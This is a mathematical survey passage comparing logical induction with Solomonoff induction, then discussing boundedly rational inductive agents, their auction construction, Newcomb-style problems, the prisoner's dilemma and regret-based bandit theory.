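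In reply, cousin_it argued that the problem affects Bayesian reasoning in general, not just Solomonoff induction. For any prior $P$, there is a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones to which $P$ gives the lower probability. Another prior, $H$, predicts these odd bits perfectly but gives each even bit a 50% chance of being 1. An equal mixture of $P$ and $H$ never learns that the even bits are 1. $P$ loses at least one bit of log score on every odd bit and $H$ loses exactly one on every even bit, so $P$'s weight in the mixture never exceeds $H$'s. Even if $P$ predicts the even bits with certainty, the mixture never gives a 1 in an even position a probability above 2/3. cousin_it thought any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian, and so was reluctant to accept the complaint.

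Garrabrant agreed that it was a complaint against Bayes, but only for cases in which "the real world is probability 0 in your prior". In other words, the trouble requires misspecification. If a hypothesis with weight $2^{-100}$ predicts all the data correctly, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. Each forecast of 10% for something that then happens costs 3.3 bits, so the mixture can make that error at most 30 times. (The phrase "probability 0" needs some care, since an endless run of fair coin tosses has probability zero even under the correct hypothesis. The condition that matters is whether any hypothesis describes the source.)

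This answer seems right, and it is no objection to Bayesian updating by a learner whose hypotheses include the truth. With unlimited computation, a learner's hypotheses need not be misspecified for mathematics. Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a short program that searches all proofs up to length $10^{100}$, prints 1 for each sentence it proves and 0 for each it refutes, and tosses a coin for the rest. $M$ includes this program as a hypothesis, and it would fit all the proofs that any realistic learner will see.

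A bounded learner can't run that program in time. Its hypotheses have to be fast, and no fast program answers every mathematical question correctly, because some questions are about computations that provably take longer than any polynomial limit. So no hypothesis is right about all of mathematics, but many are right about part of it. One might correctly identify a family of true sentences, and another might assign a 10% probability to a far digit of π being a 7. Garrabrant described part of the point of logical induction as letting a hypothesis get credit for predicting a sub-pattern well without having to predict everything else.

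Patched copies don't solve the problem for a time-limited mixture if answers arrive late, although Garrabrant expected in 2015 that they would. If a program gives poor probabilities for one family of questions, a patched version does better on them, and over enough questions this advantage should outweigh the penalty for a longer program. But the method rewarded programs for getting all the answers right together. In the earlier example of the hard bits $b$ and $c$, a patched program that gives $b$ its proper probability of 1/3 is more accurate about $b$ but less likely to get every answer right than a program that reuses an old guess, so the method favors the program that reuses the guess.

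A trader can bet on only the questions about $b$. If the faulty probabilities that Garrabrant calculated, 4/9 and 5/9, were prices, selling a share would gain about 11 or 22 cents on average, and the old guess wouldn't affect the outcome.

### Two bits that are both unknown

Mathematical patterns often relate sentences when none of them has yet been proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claims that a slow program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on the same input. A reasoner who sees that the claims can't both be true should give them probabilities that add up to at most 1, long before anyone can finish running the program.

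Kosoy objected to cousin_it that the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues doesn't cover relations like this. Suppose bit 200 always equals bit 199. The theorem covers predicting bit 200 after the learner has seen the first 199 bits, but not whether, after 150 bits, the learner gives the two bits the same probability of being 1 or expects them to be equal. Kosoy considered the main advantages of logical induction to be its ability to learn such relations and its limits on computation.

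The 2026 bounds of Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't change this, because they also concern the error on one bit given all the bits before it. They describe how fast the learner converges on predictions that the earlier theorem already covered.

Two related methods do provide the missing kind of guarantee. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, adapts the market construction of logical induction to sequences of observations. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that agree on some feature of the data and may differ on everything else. For any countable list of such models, Kosoy proves that some forecaster's predictions converge to every model on the list that the true source satisfies. For example, if the list includes a model in which each even bit repeats the preceding odd bit, and the data follow that pattern, the forecaster's probability that the two bits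 of a future pair will be equal approaches 1, even before either bit is revealed. This holds for the next pair or for the one any fixed number of pairs ahead, even if an opponent picks the odd bits after seeing the forecasts. The paper doesn't analyse how much computation the forecaster needs.

Kusum proves a similar result for Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, covering any computable condition on the next $m$ bits. If a condition on the next two bits takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total squared error in the probability the predictor assigns to it is at most about 70, plus a constant. As before, the proof compares the predictor with patched versions of its own forecasts, this time changed in blocks of $m$ bits.

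## With unlimited time, would the two learners agree?

A logical inductor's price for a sentence changes from day to day, whereas $M$ is a fixed ideal with no time limit, so a fair comparison uses the limits of the prices. With those limits, the two learners would eventually make the same predictions on data from any computable source. They would still disagree about arithmetic, where $M$ gives probability zero to possibilities that have positive probability under the inductor.

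### The limiting probabilities

Let $P_\infty(\varphi)$ be the limit of the price of φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this limit exists for every sentence, since a trader that never holds more than one share can exploit a market in which a price does not converge.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this: provable sentences have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and if A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. A trader enforces each condition. Suppose A settles at 30 cents, B at 40 and "A or B" at 80, and the deductive process has shown that A and B aren't both true. A trader can sell one share of "A or B" and buy one share each of A and B. This brings in 10 cents, the holdings cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the trade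 every day.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. As in the earlier example, a buyer can exploit the market if the price falls towards 0, and a seller can if it rises towards 1. An inductor may still price the sentence at 0 on any particular day, because changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion.

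Theories with infinitely many axioms need a stronger result. If each axiom had an independent probability of 1/2, the probability that all of them are true would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with what the inductor already accepts, then there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, for every $n$, $P_\infty$ gives a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ to the first $n$ axioms all being true.

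The proof uses a trader for each number $k$. Trader $k$ buys at most $k+1$ shares in these combined sentences and pays less than $1/(k+1)$ dollars for each, so it spends at most \$1. If the prices fell towards zero, it would eventually own all $k+1$ shares and gain at least $k$ dollars in a world where all the axioms hold. Each trader's gain is limited, but one trader can copy many of them at reduced scale. For each $j$, it copies trader $j2^j$ at scale $2^{-j}$. It would risk at most \$1 in total and gain at least $j-1$ dollars for every $j$, so it would exploit the market.

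### Predicting bits

To compare $P_\infty$ with $M$, we can add new symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language. Each states that a certain bit is 1, and the axioms say nothing about any of them. Let $P_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence that the bits begin with the string $x$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $P_\infty$ dominates $M$:

$$P_\infty(x) \ge C \cdot M(x)$$

for some constant $C > 0$ and every $x$.

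$M$ is lower semicomputable, so traders can approximate it from below, with estimates that improve each day. Trader $k$ has one dollar and buys shares in "the bits begin with $x$" whenever the price is less than $1/(2(k+1))$ of its current estimate of $M(x)$. Trader 9, for example, buys at less than a twentieth of the estimate. If $M(x)$ is 1/1,000, its dollar buys over 20,000 shares, and their combined payoff under $M$ averages over \$20.

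The trader may spread its dollar over many strings, but the average payoff is still over \$20. $M$'s total weight is at most 1, so at least one sequence must pay that much. The axioms cannot rule out that sequence, because they don't constrain the bits. If $P_\infty$ didn't dominate $M$, every such trader would find underpriced strings, and a combined trader like the one above would exploit the market.

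The convergence theorem for $M$ assumes only dominance, so it also holds for $P_\infty$. If the data come from a computable source, the predictions of $P_\infty$ and $M$ both converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. $P_\infty$ needs no rescaling because its probabilities add up to 1. It is limit-computable, as are $M$'s predictions.

The constant $C$ may be tiny, though. In the algorithm, the cap on a trader a million places down the list is a number with about 300,000 digits. With that cap alone, $P_\infty$ could be smaller than $M$ by a factor that large, or about a million bits of extra log loss.

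### What M gives no chance

$M$ does not dominate $P_\infty$ in return. The proof uses infinite bit strings that "separate" programs that halt with output 0 from programs that halt with output 1. With all programs numbered, bit $n$ is 0 if program $n$ is of the first kind, 1 if it is of the second, and either value otherwise. No program can compute such a string, because another program could then use that program to look up its own bit and output the opposite.

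$P_\infty$ gives the set of separating strings positive probability. A program can list all the requirements on these strings by running every program and adding "bit $n$ is 0" if program $n$ halts with output 0, or "bit $n$ is 1" if it halts with output 1. The requirements are consistent, so the result about infinitely many axioms applies.

$M$ gives the separating strings probability zero. Suppose instead that it gave them 0.1. For some length $k$, the $k$-bit beginnings of the separating strings would then have a total weight of at most 0.12, since this total falls towards 0.1 as $k$ grows. A program can store these beginnings because there are finitely many. To choose bit $n$, the program approximates $M$ from below on longer strings with these beginnings until it has found a total weight of 0.08, then outputs the value of bit $n$ that has more of that weight.

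If that value broke the rules, strings that don't separate would have a weight of at least 0.04. That would leave at most 0.08 of the 0.12 for the strings that do separate, but they have 0.1. So the value can't break the rules, and the program would always choose correctly. It would therefore compute a separating string, which is impossible.

The same argument doesn't work for $P_\infty$ because its approximations can fall as well as rise, so weight that a program finds on one day may disappear by the next.

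Kurt Gödel showed that the Peano axioms leave some sentences undecided. A *completion* of Peano arithmetic decides every sentence without contradiction and agrees with the axioms. Because the axioms prove the output of every program that halts, anyone with a completion could compute a separating string from it. $M$ therefore gives the set of all completions probability zero, while $P_\infty$ gives it positive probability.

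The difference seems to come from when each kind of rival has to commit to a bit. A trader that backs the separating strings can wait until program $n$ halts before buying shares in the right value of bit $n$. A program in Solomonoff's mixture has to print bit $n$ before the next one, so it can't wait to see whether program $n$ will ever halt.

### Adding axioms day by day

Conditioning $M$ on more axioms each day is an unsound way to get beliefs about arithmetic, as Garrabrant and colleagues explain. In this approach, each bit stands for a sentence, and the axioms include the logical axioms that connect different sentences. Only completions satisfy all the axioms, so the probability that $M$ gives to the axioms so far must shrink to zero. Each conditional probability is then a ratio of two numbers that approach zero, and nothing guarantees that it will behave well. cousin_it's retracted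 proposal was similar to this approach.

The probability that $M$ gives to the first $n$ axioms shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. A program that contains the number $n$ can list these axioms and search for truth values that satisfy them, so $M$ gives them a probability of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$. For a million axioms, this is at least about $2^{-30}$, ignoring a constant. But such a program may violate the next axiom. No program, even one that tosses coins, prints a completion with positive probability, so $M$'s weight has to keep moving to new programs. Garrabrant and colleagues say only that the conditional probabilities "may misbehave", and don't give an example of a bad forecast.

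The method works for a logical inductor. If an inductor has no axioms of arithmetic and we condition its prices on the first $n$ axioms on day $n$, the result is a logical inductor for arithmetic. The proof turns any trader in the conditional prices into a trader in the original ones. Suppose ψ is the conjunction of the axioms so far and costs 50 cents, while "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents. The conditional price of φ is then 40 cents. A trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and pay for it by selling 0.4 shares of ψ. If ψ is false, both holdings are worthless. If ψ is true, the trader gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 cents when φ is false, just as if it had bought φ at 40 cents. This works because the price of ψ stays above a fixed positive amount in the long run, however many axioms ψ includes.

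### Certainty about universal claims

Even with unlimited time, a logical inductor doesn't become certain of every true universal claim. One example, assuming it is true, is the claim that no proof from the Peano axioms reaches a contradiction. By another theorem of Gödel's, the axioms then can't prove this claim. They can still prove every instance of it, such as "no proof of at most a million symbols reaches a contradiction", because a computer can check all the proofs up to any given length.

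A logical inductor becomes confident in the instances long before anyone could check them. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the day-$n$ price of the claim about proofs of up to $f(n)$ symbols converges to \$1. But the axioms neither prove nor disprove the general claim, so its limiting price stays below \$1.

This is consistent with the earlier result that $M$ comes to expect all ravens to be black, which $P_\infty$ shares because it dominates $M$. That result covers only observations numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The usual axioms of arithmetic can't state that counting up from 1 reaches every number, so they allow worlds in which every ordinary instance holds and the only counterexample is a "number" larger than all of these.

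In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's belief in a universal claim should approach certainty as it sees all the instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if a computable method converges to certainty in every true universal claim and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the more complex form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that…". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises their result in its 2014 announcement *New report*.

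A sentence about its own price shows how this can happen. Suppose a program's prices converge to coherent probabilities that give every true universal claim probability 1. Let δ be the sentence "for every $n$, there is a day after day $n$ when the price of this sentence is below $1/n$".

If δ were false, then for some $n$ the price would be at least $1/n$ on every day after day $n$. This would be a true universal claim that a computer can check for each day, so it would have probability 1. It implies that δ is false, so the price of δ would converge to zero. But then the price would fall below every $1/n$, and δ would be true. So δ is true, and its price therefore converges to zero.

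A computable method thus can't at once be coherent in the limit, become certain of every true universal claim, and avoid giving probability zero to sentences that nobody can refute. Logical inductors give up the certainty. That seems the smaller loss, because a reasoner can still give a true universal claim a high probability short of 1, whereas conditioning on evidence can't raise a true sentence's probability from zero.

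### Is computability the important difference?

Solomonoff induction has computable versions, which limit the programs, and logical induction has uncomputable versions, which remove the time limit from the traders. Vanessa Kosoy therefore objected that it is misleading to contrast the two learners by calling the first uncomputable and the second computable, as people often do.

Without time limits, neither method is computable. Putnam's construction defeats any computable predictor, and a trader with enough time to calculate the day's prices can exploit any computable market. Even with unlimited time, a trader that knew every theorem wouldn't force all prices to be right on the first day, because the logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited gains.

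The exact time limit on traders also matters less than one might expect. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that an ordinary logical inductor, read only on days $2^{2^n}$, withstands traders that run in time exponential in $n$. The fourth reading is on day 65,536 and the fifth is on about day 4.3 billion. The days grow so quickly that, apart from a limited number of early readings, a polynomial-time trader has had time by the $n$th reading to do anything an exponential-time trader could do by step $n$.

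Two differences remain when the learners have matching computational limits. A trader can specialise in part of the data or in relations between unsettled sentences, while a program's weight depends on everything it predicts. The two methods also converge to different probabilities. As a computer runs Solomonoff's programs for longer, its estimate of a fixed string's probability rises to $M$. The market's price for the same string converges to $P_\infty$, which dominates $M$ but isn't dominated by it. The traders' time limits don't prevent this, because they apply to each day separately. A trader that needs a century to evaluate a string can still bet on it afterwards, as long as the question is still unsettled.

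Not all of this depends on the market. Demski proposed a computable method in 2012 that is also coherent in the limit, and *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* compares a version of it with $M$ using the same dominance test. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of logical inductors is how early their beliefs become reasonable, not what they converge to.

### Two logical inductors

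Two logical inductors can also disagree. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* takes one inductor and, for each day $n$, the sentence "this inductor's price for this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". The inductor's price for the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ converges to 50 cents as $n$ grows. A second inductor allows its traders enough time to calculate the first one's prices, so its own day-$n$ prices converge to \$1 for the true sentences and \$0 for the false ones. Both are logical inductors for ordinary polynomial-time traders, yet their prices for the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ still differ by about 50 cents however large $n$ gets. They eventually agree on each of these sentences, because the deductive process proves or disproves it.

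The average of these two markets isn't a logical inductor. It prices the true sentences at about 75 cents and the false ones at about 25. A trader can tell them apart from the price alone, buy the true ones and sell the false ones, and gain about 25 cents each time. Universal priors don't have this problem, because if two priors each dominate every computable distribution, so does their average.

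Any two versions of $M$ dominate each other, because changing the universal computer changes the probability of any string by at most a constant factor. *Universal Inductors*, which restates logical induction in terms of bit strings, leaves open whether the limits of any two inductors also dominate each other.

### Starting from the final answer

Every market with constant prices fails the logical induction criterion, even one that uses the limiting prices $P_\infty$ from the first day. Diffractor proves this in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*.

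The proof can reuse the bits $b_1, b_2, \ldots$. There are $2^m$ strings of $m$ bits, and their prices add up to \$1, so at least one costs no more than $2^{-m}$ dollars. A trader goes through all the strings in order. Each day it sells its shares and spends \$1 on the next string. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never has more than \$1 at risk. But when it reaches a string that costs $2^{-20}$ dollars, it owns over a million shares, which are worth over a million dollars in worlds where the bits begin with that string. These possible gains have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. If prices can change, the trader may have to sell for less than it paid, and its losses could add up to more than \$1.

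Diffractor suggested that the criterion might be too strict and considered two ways to relax it. One would ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The worlds in this example have no finite description, since $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to any sequence that a program can list. The other would require the trader's value to tend to infinity, not just reach occasional new highs. This trader would fail that requirement because it is down a dollar in any given world on most days.

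The second change probably isn't enough. A commenter sketched a trader that buys a share in φ₁, a share in "φ₁ and φ₂", and so on, choosing the sentences so that the $n$-th purchase costs at most $2^{-n}$ dollars. If a combination turns out to be too expensive, the trader sells at the unchanged price and tries another sentence. It spends at most \$1 in total, and if all its sentences are true, the value of its holdings grows forever.

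Demski found the result puzzling but not a serious objection. A logical inductor still learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones, so its beliefs improve in a clear sense. Demski also described unpublished work on a weaker criterion, under which a trader has to actually make the money. The limiting prices can meet this criterion even when they are constant. As Demski recalled the theorem, any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. Demski warned that this description was rough. Sam Eisenstat found most of the proof, which Demski had not written up when a reader later asked about it.

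If the theorem holds in that form, the two criteria differ only for markets built for a particular deductive process. The constant market is one of these, because its prices already contain everything the process will ever prove. A learner that has to work with any deductive process can't start with that knowledge, so the weaker criterion wouldn't allow it anything the original forbids.

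## Can a bounded learner's guarantees extend from beliefs to decisions?

A logical inductor's guarantees apply to its prices, and even good prices don't determine how to act. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, lists as a drawback that the logical inductor is "not a decision-making algorithm". The inductor doesn't choose which questions to work on, so it spends time on questions whose answers nobody needs.

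An agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each option, and takes the option with the highest estimate, can go on choosing the worse option forever. Suppose the agent can take either \$5 or \$10 every day. A trader with most of the market's money could bet that the agent will end up with nothing if it takes the \$10. This lowers the estimate for the \$10, so the agent takes the \$5. Bets about what happens if it takes the \$10 then become void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day, and no other trader can profit by correcting the price. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with pointing out this difficulty.

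A decision-maker sees only the reward of the option it took, so it sometimes has to follow doubtful advice to find out whether the advice is good. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld pointed out that you can ignore someone's predictions and still find out later whether they were right, but if you ignore someone's advice to exercise more, you never learn whether the advice was good.

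### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues build their theory around such tests. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite list of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it in each round. An agent that meets two conditions is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

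The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ is its reward, the average overestimation after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t),$$

and in the long run this must not stay above zero by any fixed amount.

The other condition, called coverage, applies when a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. The agent is then said to reject the hypothesis in that round. It may keep rejecting a hypothesis forever only if it also keeps testing it, by taking the option it recommends, and the promises fail. If $h_t$ is the promise and $M$ is the set of test rounds, the hypothesis has the record

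$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

which must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 but following it yields only 0.7, its record falls by 0.2 with each test, so the agent can keep rejecting it. A hypothesis that predicts 0.7 and always yields 0.7 keeps its record at zero, and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it by raising its own estimate to at least 0.7. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it must then receive at least that much on average.

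A simpler rule would do without promises and follow whichever hypothesis has earned the most reward when tested. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this rule can favor the worse of two hypotheses. Suppose the options are numbers and the reward is the number chosen. One hypothesis always picks the highest number, and its rival picks the lowest number above 1/2, if there is one. If the agent tests "highest" only on the choice between 0.2 and 0.4, and the rival only on the choice between 0.6 and 0.9, "highest" earns 0.4 and the rival earns 0.6, so the agent prefers the rival. With promises, "highest" can promise 0.4 for the first choice and 0.9 for the second, and its reward matches its promise whichever choice the agent tests it on.

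### A payment or a digit of π

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each round. In round $t$, one pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π, and the other pays an amount announced in advance, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it should choose the digit when the announced amount is 0.3 and the announced amount when it is 0.6, for an average of 0.55.

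The ban on overestimation alone doesn't achieve this. An agent could always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. Its estimates and rewards would both average 1/2, so it would satisfy the ban even though every estimate would be useless.

If we add a hypothesis that always recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount, the agent can reject it only finitely many times, because it never breaks a promise. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least the payment on offer, 0.3 or 0.6, and its average reward must be at least 0.45. But the agent could still achieve that average by taking the payment every time.

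The last step adds a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, the average reward from the tests is 0.5 and the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must therefore stop rejecting this hypothesis too. Because similar hypotheses can promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, the agent's estimate in the limit is at least 1/2 in every round.

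Together, these conditions push the estimate to at least 0.5 when the payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when the payment is 0.6. The agent must earn an average of 0.55, and without a way to predict the digits, it can do this only by choosing correctly in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

### An offer that pays only if refused

Logical omniscience causes a different problem when the payoffs depend on the agent itself. In what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and an offer that pays 1 if the agent's program would refuse it and 0 otherwise.

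Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical fact, including what its own program will do, and always takes the better option. If it knows it will refuse the offer, it knows the offer is worth 1, so it accepts. If it knows it will accept, it knows the offer is worth 0, so it refuses. Either way, it does the opposite of what it knew it would do, so no such agent can exist, even though the choice is easy to describe and carry out.

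A BRIA avoids this difficulty. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 1/2. The payment always matches this promise, so the agent's estimate and its average reward must both eventually be at least 1/2. Since the offer pays nothing whenever the agent accepts it, the agent must take the sure payment in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Another hypothesis might always recommend accepting the offer and promise a reward of 1. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis, but the tests can be rare. If the agent accepts only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it runs seven tests in the first million rounds. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1, which justifies rejecting it in between. The theory never has to define the reward that a refused offer would have given.

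### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis on the list also gets a small allowance. For example, hypothesis $i$ can get

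$$\frac{1}{n\,i^2}$$

in round $n$, starting once $n$ is greater than $i$.

No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so no balance becomes negative, and the hypotheses' total losses can't exceed the total allowance. These losses equal the agent's total overestimation, because each winner pays the agent's estimate and receives the reward. With the allowance above, the total overestimation is less than 24 after a million rounds, or about 0.00002 per round, and the average tends to zero.

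The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis's balance is too low to cover a bid of its full promise, so the balance is below 1. The balance is also at least the hypothesis's total allowance plus its record. Since the total allowance grows without limit, the record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. The agent therefore meets both conditions.

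A larger allowance lets good hypotheses win sooner, but it also gives bad hypotheses more money to lose by overestimating. Suppose the tenth hypothesis is excellent but the winning bid is always 0.5. With the allowance above, it takes about $5 \times 10^{22}$ rounds to save enough to win for the first time. Replacing $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ in the formula would cut this to about 800 rounds, but would raise the limit on total overestimation after a million rounds from 24 to about 3,300.

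Most of the computation goes into running the hypotheses. If each takes at most on the order of $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, the whole auction takes on the order of $g(t)\,q(t)$ steps, where $q$ can be any quickly computable function that grows without limit, however slowly. For instance, $q(t)$ could be $\log_2 \log_2 t$, which is only about 4.3 in round one million. The auction keeps the factor $q(t)$ small by adding hypotheses to its list very slowly.

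The extra factor can't be removed entirely. If an agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option. This is Putnam's diagonal construction again, and it rules out such an agent as long as there are infinitely many rounds in which the agent has at least two options and its estimate is below 1.

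The auction is far faster than the market maker of Garrabrant and colleagues because it only has to find the highest bid. But it can't replace a logical inductor. Oesterheld told Filan that if the options were possible prices for a bet on a coin toss, a BRIA would choose the right price in almost all rounds but still choose every other price infinitely often, whereas a logical inductor's prices converge. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could also make an agent's estimates coherent.

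### What a BRIA earns

Suppose that in every round a fast program can compute a number $L_t$ and identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of $L_t$ in the long run. As with the sure payment, the proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly $L_t$.

This partly protects the agent from Dutch books. If it can always decline a bet and keep its money, no bookie can go on taking a fixed average amount from it. The protection is weaker than a logical inductor's, because the total loss can still grow without bound. In the adversarial offer, the agent loses 1/2 on each of infinitely many tests.

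The same theorem gives an answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you not to take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box pays a million dollars every time, so a BRIA learns to do that. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, because the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty when you choose.

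Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for uncertain payoffs. If an option has independent random payoffs whose means a fast program can compute, then with probability 1 a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. For fixed payoff sequences, such as the digits of π, they require that no program within a certain time limit can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds whose average payoff differs from the stated mean.

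That time limit has to be long enough to run the agent, not just the hypotheses, so that the digits look random to the agent too. The agent decides when to test each hypothesis, and if its test rounds happened to match the rounds with bad payoffs, a hypothesis would appear to overestimate its payoffs even when it didn't.

### Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

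Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by always defecting, so by the theorem on guaranteed payoffs each BRIA averages at least 0.3. Conversely, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than 0.3, and for any sets of hypotheses, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Mutual cooperation is one such pattern. BRIAs consider only the current round's reward, so their cooperation doesn't depend on fear of later punishment, as it does in the usual results about repeated games.

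To see how the proof works, suppose both agents always estimate 0.6 and cooperate in 95% of rounds. Each earns at least 0.665 on average, so neither overestimates. They use the remaining rounds for tests, in which one agent tries a move and the other responds with the move that gives it the lowest payoff. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.8 is tested only when the other player also defects, so it earns 0.3 and its record falls. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.8 earns even less.

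The proof relies on the agents coordinating their tests, and on their freedom under the criterion to choose which rounds count as tests. It shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but not that they usually will. Oesterheld explained to Filan that a BRIA playing against an exact copy of itself does learn to cooperate, because the copy always makes the same move, so defecting never yields more than 0.3. If hypotheses can defect at times unrelated to the other player's moves, defecting can yield 1, and cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

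### Why not use regret?

The standard theory of repeated choices with hidden payoffs deals with bandit problems, named after slot machines. In each round, a player pulls one of several arms and sees only that arm's reward. Regret is the reward the player would have earned by following the best expert, minus the reward it earned. Calculating regret requires a reward for every arm, including those the player didn't pull.

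A deterministic player can't always keep its regret low. Suppose a device predicts which of two boxes the player will open and puts a dollar in the other one. The player never gets anything. After 1,000 rounds, one box must have held the dollar at least 500 times, so the player's regret against always opening that box is at least \$500. The usual solution is to choose at random in a way the device can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always do this in practice, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on it.

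Even when an agent can randomize, it may have to accept low rewards to keep its regret low. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs depend on the probability $p$ that the agent chooses option A. Option A pays $1/4 + p/2$, and option B pays $p/4$ more than option A.

| Probability of choosing A | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
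| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that always chooses A earns three times as much as one that always chooses B, but only the agent that chooses B has no regret. A BRIA that doesn't randomise gets 0.75 whenever it chooses A, so it learns to earn at least 0.75 on average.

People who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem may reply that B is the right choice here too, since it always gives a higher reward than A in the same round. A variant avoids this dispute by making the two rewards equal in each round. Every policy then has zero regret, but always choosing A still earns 0.75 and always choosing B earns 0.25, so regret doesn't reflect a large difference in reward.

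In all these examples, the payoffs depend on how the agent chooses. When payoffs don't depend on this, regret is well defined and provides a limit on losses after a given number of rounds, which the BRIA criterion lacks.

### Regret against a worst case

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, keep regret but change what it measures. Their hypotheses describe the environment only in part. For each arm, a hypothesis gives a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes, and in each round an adversary may pick any distribution in the true hypothesis's set. The value of an arm is its expected reward under the worst of these distributions. If $V^*$ is the value of the best arm, the regret after $T$ rounds is

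$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, one arm's average reward is between 0.6 and 0.8 and another's is between 0.3 and 1. Then $V^*$ is 0.6, and a good learner has to earn nearly 0.6 per round but doesn't have to match the 1 that the second arm might have yielded. This resembles the BRIA theorem on guaranteed payoffs, except that the learner must discover the guarantee from a class of hypotheses that includes the true one.

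Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner for a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about average outcomes. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better. But several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they have no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP.

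They also explain why a limit on running time can mean little without a limit on how slowly the learner improves. Any learner can put off a long computation until enough rounds have passed that its running time is small in comparison. The learner's average regret still tends to zero, so they count a learner as efficient only if its regret is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times $T^{1-\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. The same caution applies to the auction, which runs almost as fast as its hypotheses because the BRIA criterion lets it wait arbitrarily long before adding new ones.

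### Rewards that come later

A BRIA also ignores the effects of its choices on later rounds. If a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers all rewards for the next 1,000 days, a BRIA learns to take the blue box. This makes the theory poorly suited to deciding what to think about, since the benefit of a computation usually comes after the time spent on it.

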